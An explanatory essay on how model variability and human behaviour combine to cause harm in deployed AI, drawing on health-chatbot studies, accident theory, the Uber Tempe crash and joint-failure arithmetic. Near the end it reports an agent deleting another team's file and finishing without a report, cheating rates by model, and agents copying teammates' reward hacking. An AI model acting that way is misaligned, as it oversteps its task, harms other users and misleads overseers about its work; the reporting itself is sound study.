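# The combined risk of unpredictable algorithms and unpredictable human behaviour in deployed AI systems

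## What a socio-technical deployment is, and what is unpredictable in it

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it operates. A chatbot that advises the public on symptoms is a good example because researchers have run unusually careful experiments on it. Someone at home types that they have had a bad headache since the afternoon and asks whether it could be stress. After reading the reply, they have to decide whether to go to bed, ring a doctor in the morning or leave for the hospital now. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to its chatbot.

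The model produces the words. Here it is a large language model (LLM), which developers train on huge amounts of text. The user reaches it only through the interface, which includes the chat window, the instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message, the memory of earlier conversations, any medical records the user has connected and the permission prompts for reading them. The operator is the company that runs the service, decides which model answers and replaces it from time to time. Bystanders are people who typed nothing but are still affected. If the user asks about their child's headache, the child is a bystander and has the most at stake. Patients who wait longer because a chatbot sends too many others to hospital are bystanders too. The remaining parts are organisations: the health service that takes the call, the regulator, and the operator's own business with its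 targets and release dates.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI system" broadly. (AUC is a standard score of a model's accuracy.) The definition includes technical parts, such as data pipelines, training and user interfaces, and human ones, such as how people frame the problem, choose metrics, approve releases and respond to incentives. This breadth makes it hard to attribute a failure to one cause. The paper argues for it because harm reaches people through the behaviour of the whole system in deployment, meaning when real people use it for a real purpose and not in a test.

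### Where the machine varies

A machine error is an output or action that is wrong or harmful in a given case. A chatbot's answers vary for several reasons, which makes its errors harder to manage.

One source of unpredictability is chance. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can remove this randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, but some variation remains because rounding and the load on shared servers slightly alter the arithmetic. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on web research and customer service tasks, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. Models that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others, including models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

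Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured the same thing for health advice. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on an online consultation site and submitted each one three times to each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, in a fresh session with no memory or connected records. They used both the ordinary ChatGPT window and the API, which programmers and most evaluators use, and collected 600 replies. Another 126 came from Health in ChatGPT, the product's dedicated health mode.

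The overlap between two replies is the number of items found in both divided by the number found in either. If one reply mentions a routine appointment and the emergency department, and the next mentions both and adds self-care, the overlap is two thirds. Repeat runs overlapped slightly more than this on levels of care, by 0.69 to 0.75 on average, depending on model and channel. The overlap was 0.59 to 0.66 for diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals, and only 0.17 to 0.18 for the web pages that GPT-5.4 cited. Replies typically mentioned three or four levels of care, and the measure counts them all equally, so it doesn't show how often the main recommendation changed, which the person with the headache would most want to know.

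Using the model through ChatGPT or through the API also made a difference, though it affected the manner of the responses more than their content. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of runs in ChatGPT and 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the API. An evaluator who tests through the API is testing a somewhat different product from the one the public uses, and a model update can reverse the difference.

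A model's answers can also change with the wording of its input. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote clinical cases in more colourful or more anxious language, or changed the patient's apparent gender. They then asked five models and ten physicians whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points under the colourful rewrite. Because a rewrite may change the clinical content as well as the style, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. MedGemma-27B, the least accurate of the five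 models on the original cases, lost only 1.3 points, so a more accurate model is not necessarily less sensitive to rewording.

These are old models, and GPT-4o itself produced the rewrites. Rabanser and colleagues found modest gains in the latest models, but sensitivity to simple rephrasing still varied considerably between models. Ordinary users rephrase often. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that they reorder their requirements, add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through.

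*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. One pair of messages is not enough to tell whether the wording or chance made the difference.

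Unfamiliar conditions also cause problems. Kroll and colleagues note that simulation tests depend on somebody anticipating the conditions of use. Testers can simulate fog for a self-driving car, for example, because they have thought of fog. In one conversation from the UK trial, a model recommended part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency line. However, when Rabanser and colleagues deliberately broke the tools their models relied on and changed the format of the data, most models performed nearly as well as before. The researchers tested only some of the disruptions that occur in real use.

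Finally, models perform unevenly on tasks that look alike. When Bean and colleagues gave their three models the full scenarios with no human in between, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%. Llama 3 was the best of the three at the first task (99.2%) and the worst at the second (48.8%). The person with the headache sees these as one question, but a reply that names the illness correctly is weak evidence that its advice on what to do is also correct. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the unevenness is worth checking for in any model.

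### Where people vary

Human unpredictability is variation in what people ask, reveal, believe and do that designers cannot foresee in individual cases. Some of it comes from differences between people. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists fourteen relevant characteristics of users, including memory, literacy, emotional state and the illness for which they are using the device. In the UK trial, several participants mostly asked closed questions, which limited how useful the chatbot's answers could be. Two seem to have treated it as human-like, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another apparently withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

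The same person also feels different from hour to hour, which researchers can measure by asking several times a day. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Fatigue in Adults with Cerebral Palsy*, 61% of the variation in reported fatigue was within individuals, and nearly all of that occurred from moment to moment within a day. *The variability of emotions, physical complaints, intention, and self-efficacy* found that in older adults, between 43% and 56% of the variation in feelings such as anxiety and irritation arose within one person on one day. Neither study involved chatbots, but a frightened person at midnight probably writes a different message from the one they would have written at lunch, and tone is what changed the models' answers in the triage experiment.

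*Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* separates random fluctuation in a person's behaviour from structured responses to a situation, such as being more outgoing in familiar company. Designers could in principle learn the structured part. For example, if people in pain tend to write tersely, designers could plan for short messages.

People also adapt to the machine. A user who has had a month of good answers may stop checking them, and another may give up on the system after one absurd answer. The best-known hazard of trusting a system too much is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Because people adapt, a trial with first-time users may be a poor guide to how the same people behave six months later.

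People also use systems in ways nobody planned. OpenAI first built its health feature as a separate space inside ChatGPT, but more than 70% of the health conversations among people with access took place outside it, for instance while they were planning meals. The company responded by letting users draw on their connected records in any conversation. Pu and colleagues found a smaller mismatch between design and use in August 2026. They selected the health mode by hand for all 50 questions, and it failed to activate for eight. All eight were about someone else's health, which is a common kind of question because parents ask about their children.

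### Misuse, disuse and "use error"

The standard vocabulary for what people do with automation comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor poorly or decide badly; the term doesn't imply malice. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, leaving those people with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

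*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of people relying on automation too much and another of people relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

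Disuse often has a reasonable cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If one headache in a thousand comes from a brain bleed, and a chatbot warns everyone who has a bleed but also 5% of everyone else, then about 51 of every thousand users with headaches get the warning, and 50 of those have no bleed. Some of them will ignore the next warning. It is hard to predict which ones, because trust, workload and perceived risk affect one another and individuals differ widely.

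Safety engineers say "use error" rather than "user error" because the older phrase implies that the user is to blame. The FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must be harmful or potentially harmful, and device failure must not be its only cause. The user need not have been careless. Sabotage and recklessness are classed separately as "abnormal use" when interface design cannot reasonably control them. In a slide presentation on device standards, the FDA says that a manufacturer that attributes a failure to user error is still responsible for a defect, because it should have considered human factors during design. The agency also advises manufacturers to rank use errors more by severity than by probability, since many are discovered only by watching people use the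 device.

### Unpredictability and error

Being unpredictable is different from being wrong, and the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use reflects this difference. If *p* is the share of repeated runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its score on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

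A constant failure may be easier to manage than an intermittent one. If a chatbot always gives the Australian emergency number, the operator can print the right number at the top of the screen. A model that is right four times in five is better on average, but the user cannot tell which answers are wrong. Trusting it fully is a mistake, and so is ignoring it. A reliable signal of confidence would help. Recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely, but on the web research tasks they have not become noticeably better at giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones. Consistency alone does not make a system safe, since a chatbot that told every user with a bleed to go to bed could cause deaths before anybody noticed.

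The distinction also applies to people. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* contrasts bias, which can push decisions in a fairly predictable direction, with noise, which makes them inconsistent both between judges and within the same judge. Automation bias is predictable in this sense, because a designer can expect some users to over-trust a chatbot without knowing which ones. This is a reason to be wary when a company describes a harm as unforeseeable. *Trust Is Not Enough*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that some events are too random for any system to predict individually, which sets a minimum error rate, but objects that developers use this randomness to shift blame from themselves.

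There are three main positions on how to reduce the harm. Kroll and colleagues argue that it comes from the way people, machines and organisations affect one another, so neither a more reliable model nor a better-trained user is enough. Others think the problem lies in the model and should shrink as models become more accurate, more consistent and better at working out what people need. A third group thinks the problem lies in the people, and would train them better or take them out of the decision.

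## The view that the risk lies in the interaction

Kroll and colleagues draw on several decades of research into industrial disasters. The best-known book in that field is *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) attributes the meltdown to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as trained, which made the situation worse.

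### Normal accidents

Perrow argues that two features of a system make accidents like this unavoidable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where processes cannot wait, there is only one way to do the job, and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since everyone can see what has gone wrong when a part gives way. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one. A nuclear plant has both features, so Perrow calls its accidents "normal", meaning that they may be very rare but no amount of care will eliminate them. Where the worst case could kill hundreds of people, he recommends redesigning the system, scaling it back or giving it up.

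A symptom chatbot is complex in this sense, because its answer depends on wording that nobody planned and the user's next step depends on the answer. How tightly coupled it is depends on the illness. Someone with a tension headache can ask again tomorrow or talk to a pharmacist, but someone with a bleed around the brain may die before then. An operator would tighten the coupling by letting the chatbot cancel appointments on its own.

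### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts much of this but thinks Perrow was wrong to assume that accidents start with something failing. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival. Its legs produced a burst of spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

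This is why Leveson and colleagues separate reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while poisoning its neighbours, and an engineer who examines a single valve can tell how reliable it is but not whether the plant is safe. In Leveson's theory, safety depends on constraints that the whole system has to enforce, such as keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. Accidents happen when these constraints are not adequately enforced, often because the human or machine in control has a mistaken picture of the situation, as when the lander's software wrongly registered that it was on the ground.

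The same thing could happen with the headache. Suppose the chatbot's specification requires it to answer the question and list the warning signs that call for urgent care. A user asks whether stress can cause headaches. The chatbot correctly answers that it can, and adds that a sudden, severe headache needs immediate attention. Her headache did start suddenly, but that was hours ago and a painkiller has dulled it, so she decides the warning doesn't apply and goes to bed with an untreated bleed. The answer was accurate and her reading of it was understandable, but no part of the system had the job of enforcing the constraint that mattered, which was that nobody with signs of a bleed should finish the conversation thinking it safe to wait.

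Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's theory to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He begins with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of his examples is software that predicts crime. Developers can remove a measurable bias from the model's outputs, but if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers will still make more arrests there. Those arrests become the data for retraining the model. In this tradition, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, so the designer's analysis has to cover the police as well as the model.

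Dobbe also says that any controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the result, and a model of the process it controls. He uses this list to diagnose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring system. The system relied on illegitimate inputs, did not model what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards against making one. This is a fair description, but it would be more impressive if someone had used the list to predict the scandal.

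AI developers test models against benchmarks, train them to resist malicious inputs and add filters for unsafe outputs. Kroll and colleagues accept that this work is necessary, but argue that all of it concerns components, and that good components do not guarantee a safe system. They also object to companies keeping a human "in the loop" to shift responsibility. If a medical chatbot recommends drugs that are dangerous together, the blame falls on the nurse who is now expected to notice.

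The paper is closer to Leveson than to Perrow on whether accidents can be foreseen. The accidents Perrow describes come from combinations of failures that nobody could have anticipated. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that disasters are freak accidents of this kind, because people inside the organisation usually knew about the hazard. For example, engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold. If this is the usual pattern, many interaction failures are preventable, and managers who heard the warning and went ahead bear much of the responsibility.

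### The crash in Tempe

Kroll and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's own data when it wrote the official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

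Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. It treated her as either standing still or travelling along the next lane like ordinary traffic. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing the road away from crosswalks.

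Only 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that she was directly in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such emergencies, the software held off braking for one second to check that the hazard was real or let the human operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften one. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

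Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber disabled both during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. This is related to automation bias, although she stopped watching the road rather than accepting a particular suggestion from the car.

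Until the autumn of 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, still used two. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the footage. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to know about the hazard.

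Herzberg crossed 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to suggest impairment. Signs on the central median prohibited crossing there, but a brick pattern on the ground, which the city later replaced with rocks, looked like a path to the road.

Any one of several changes would probably have saved Herzberg's life. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated how its own system, which had been disabled, would have responded to 20 variations of her movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Herzberg could have walked to the crosswalk.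 The evidence that a second operator would have helped is weaker because nobody could test it, but it is harder to watch television next to a colleague. Removing the one-second delay would have helped less on its own, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

None of these can be the only cause, because they all meet the same test. If the software caused the crash because better software would have prevented it, then the operator also caused it, because an attentive operator would have prevented it. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for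 a system she only partly controlled.

Uber's decisions also made each other more dangerous. Delaying the brakes for a second is defensible if somebody is watching the road, but Uber relied on one bored operator to do that. Relying on one operator is less reckless if the car can brake for itself, but the delay had weakened that safeguard.

However, the crash does not show that better software and an attentive operator are both necessary, because either alone would have prevented it. The interaction view therefore needs evidence from other crashes. Uber's new software is designed to handle people crossing away from crosswalks, but it will eventually encounter something else that its programmers did not anticipate, and someone will need to be watching. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. If that holds generally, making a system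 more reliable makes its operator less useful as a backup.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

To calculate how often the machine and the person both fail, let *M* be 1 if the machine errs on a case and 0 otherwise. Let *H* be 1 if the person misjudges the case, and so would not catch an error, and 0 otherwise. The average of *M* is *p*, the share of cases in which the machine errs, and the average of *H* is *q*, the share the person misjudges. The product *MH* is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the joint failure probability.

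The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. The averages here are *p* and *q*. The covariance is the correlation *r* multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This gives:

joint failure probability = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

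Suppose the machine errs in 5% of cases and the person misjudges 10%. The first term is then 0.005 and the square root is about 0.065. These error rates are made up for illustration.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *r* | Joint failures in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 50 |
| Errors are correlated | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 246 |
| Machine errors halved | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 166 |
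| Human misjudgements halved | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 168 |
| Correlation halved | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 148 |

A developer who multiplies the two error rates expects 50 joint failures but gets almost five times as many. Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations for doing this, and engineers have made the same mistake with hardware. The space shuttle's booster joints had a second rubber seal, called an O-ring, in case the first failed. On Challenger, the first ring's failure made the second fail too. According to Leveson and colleagues, the extra ring also made managers more willing to launch in the cold.

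Halving the machine's errors while holding *r* at 0.3 removes only about a third of the joint failures. This seems to favour the interaction view, but the result depends on people catching a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. The person misses 246 of the machine's 500 errors (49%) before the improvement and 166 of 250 (66%) after it. If they still missed 49%, joint failures would fall by half, to 123. The assumption that people catch a smaller share is plausible, since it is what the NTSB means by complacency, but somebody has to check it for each system.

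A positive correlation can also arise when the person and the machine do not affect each other. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard. The machine errs in 41% of these and the person misjudges 55%, while on the easy cases the rates are 1% and 5%, and within each group the two fail independently. The overall error rates are still 5% and 10%, but there are 230 joint failures, and *r* is about 0.28. For example, an unusual brain bleed might mislead both the chatbot and the patient, even if the patient never read the reply. The remedy in that case is to identify hard cases early. If the reply itself misleads the patient, the remedy is to change how the chatbot presents it.

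The formula also leaves out accidents in which no component is at fault. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander would be counted as having zero machine errors and zero human errors, and so would the case of the woman who went to bed with an untreated bleed. An analyst could include her case by counting the chatbot's reply as an error, but then *p* would no longer measure whether the chatbot met its specification.

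### Does "everything interacts" explain anything?

Critics can object that all the parts of any system interact, so the theory can explain every accident, but only after it has happened. Perrow's version is especially vulnerable to this objection. His book charts industries by complexity and coupling, and he admitted in a footnote that he might have placed them partly by how often they had accidents. Leveson and colleagues quote the admission and compare the chart with actual accident records. The chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which is fairly low on the chart, has always been dangerous.

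Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable. However long a system runs without an accident, one could still happen tomorrow. Analysts can also redraw the boundary of the system to make an accident count as normal or not. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation case, raises a related difficulty. The interface between two parts can itself count as a part, and a failure of interaction is then a component failure.

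How Chernobyl is classified depends on these choices. Kroll and colleagues use it as an example of a disaster in which no specific component failed. Perrow says it was not a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers all made large, avoidable mistakes. The Tempe crash would not qualify by his standard either. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called it "predictable and avoidable".

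Perrow's standard is so strict that his theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, as Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory*. Perrow agrees that component failures cause far more accidents. His theory therefore cannot support the claim that much of the harm from AI comes from interaction. Leveson's theory can, because it includes avoidable mistakes and bad management, but this breadth puts it at greater risk of explaining everything.

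The best defence is to make the claims specific. Leveson and colleagues want analysts to study the features of a particular design instead of ranking industries, and to state which constraint the system must enforce. A researcher can check whether people who describe a brain bleed leave the conversation believing that they can wait, and hazard analysis is a procedure for finding such questions before release. Perrow's theory has also had some success of this kind. He cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his predictions. Silvast and Kelman would keep teaching the theory even if it is a truism, because designers do not act as if they believe it.

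### Can organisations avoid accidents?

Perrow's other opponents doubt that accidents are inevitable. In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations that were dangerous but had long records of safety. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a description of the best of them as "nearly error free". The researchers attributed this reliability to expertise, stable technical processes, close attention to small problems and a willingness to let junior staff act. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

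The two sides have struggled to settle the dispute because both can cite the same evidence. Perrow relies on Scott Sagan, who examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons programme and found high-reliability theory inadequate. But Leveson and colleagues observe that a near miss can show either that the safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky. They think both camps misdescribed their examples. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert a landing. The organisations in these studies also had nearly complete knowledge of a technology that changed slowly, and safety rarely conflicted with their other goals.

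This seems the most persuasive reading of the dispute, and it limits what AI companies can borrow. The company behind a symptom chatbot could investigate near misses and reward staff who report problems. Kroll and colleagues recommend such practices, provided managers agree in advance to act on warnings. But the company replaces its model every few months, and it cannot train the person at home or give them a colleague. The sailor's authority to abort a landing does not transfer easily either. It works because aborting is almost always safe when there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who does so may come too close to another aircraft taking off. A chatbot that sends every doubtful case to hospital likewise moves some of the risk to other patients.

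### What would count against the view

The interaction view can be tested on a particular system. It implies that a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people do with its help, and that fixing only the model or retraining only the users will reduce harm less than expected. If harm fell in proportion to machine errors over a series of model updates, while the users and the interface stayed the same, that would strengthen the case for fixing the model. If training users had the same effect while the model stayed fixed, that would strengthen the case for retraining people.

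A more demanding test would compare cases of equal difficulty. If people misjudged those cases no more often when the machine was wrong than when it was right, the correlation between human and machine errors would come from hard cases, and redesigning the interaction would achieve little. Researchers would need to record both human and machine errors on the same cases, including the many in which no harm occurred.

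Accident reports rarely include cases where the same conditions were present but no accident happened. Perrow complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them without looking for plants that had both and no accident. The Tempe investigation has the same gap. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the company checked too little of its footage to know how many of those trips also had an operator looking at a phone.

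## The view that better models will shrink the risk

Uber's updated software would have braked for Elaine Herzberg no matter where the operator was looking. People who give priority to fixing the model generalise from cases like this one. They can accept that Uber supervised its operator badly and still argue that a car needs an operator much less if it recognises pedestrians in time.

People who hold this view argue that a model that makes fewer errors leaves users fewer to miss. Their more ambitious argument is that models may also get better at dealing with unpredictable users, as they have at other skills. Users who ask vaguely, leave out facts, believe something false or panic are hard to predict, but a good triage nurse already copes with such people all day.

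The woman who asked whether stress can cause headaches went to bed with a brain bleed. A more capable model would have asked how quickly the pain came on, learned that it took about a minute, and told her to go to hospital immediately. She would have needed no training, and the operator would not have had to redesign the screen. The model would have enforced the safety constraint that no part of the system enforced.

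Such a model would lower the machine's error rate, the user's error rate and the correlation between them. The earlier table of joint failures shows the effect of changing only one of these at a time. Halving all three together would cut joint failures in that example from 246 to about 64 in 10,000 cases.

### Can a model ask the right questions?

Microsoft published some of the best evidence on this in *Science* in October 2026. Bean and colleagues had given their models each scenario in full, but Microsoft's system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has to ask questions and order tests before it names the illness. Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's proposals. It also weighs what each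 test is likely to reveal against its cost.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On a second set of cases, from US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Microsoft also estimates that diagnosis with the system costs between a third and a half as much as with existing systems, so it does not seem to have achieved its accuracy by ordering every test available.

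The comparison on the hardest cases somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. 박 cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or to several doctors working together. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison for generalists and closer to the case of the person with the headache, and the machine still led by 33 percentage points there.

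The study is better evidence of how good these systems are than of how fast they are improving. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had already reported in June 2025 that an earlier version scored up to 85% on the journal's cases. However, the physician Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, judges that most of the performance comes from the underlying models and that the simulated panel adds to it. If so, a developer could expect some further improvement just from switching to newer underlying models.

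The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of the trend. It measures how often AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. An agent can fail a project because it misunderstands what the client wanted or because it lacks the skill to produce it. The index does not separate these failures, but a rise this large would be hard to achieve without progress on both.

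### Cheating and developers' choices

Some machine errors are especially hard for people to catch because they look like success. In one test, the security startup Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant.

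Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models on this test. Several of the rates below, including the highest, come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
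| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Replacing the worst of these models with the best would probably prevent more cheating than any amount of advice to users. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that developers' choices matter. The tracker cannot show which choices, because the models differ in many ways at once, but how a model is trained may be one of them. InternetUA mentions research, published by Anthropic in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere.

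Greater capability alone does not seem to be enough to shrink the risk. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index (41.3% against about 21%), but the two models cheated equally often. The view that better models will shrink the risk is therefore more convincing if "better" includes better behaved, and developers have to work on behaviour separately.

A low rate of cheating may also rise when a model works with other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those that saw it cheated too, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating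 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This failure arises from interaction between agents, with no human involved, and it makes a model's score when tested alone a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. Developers can reply that they now know what to train against.

Cheating also casts doubt on capability tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task. The Remote Labor Index is probably less vulnerable than most tests because it compares finished work with a professional's.

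### Higher averages and unexpected failures

A model can succeed more often without its next failure becoming easier to predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the agents may have improved by more or less than this.

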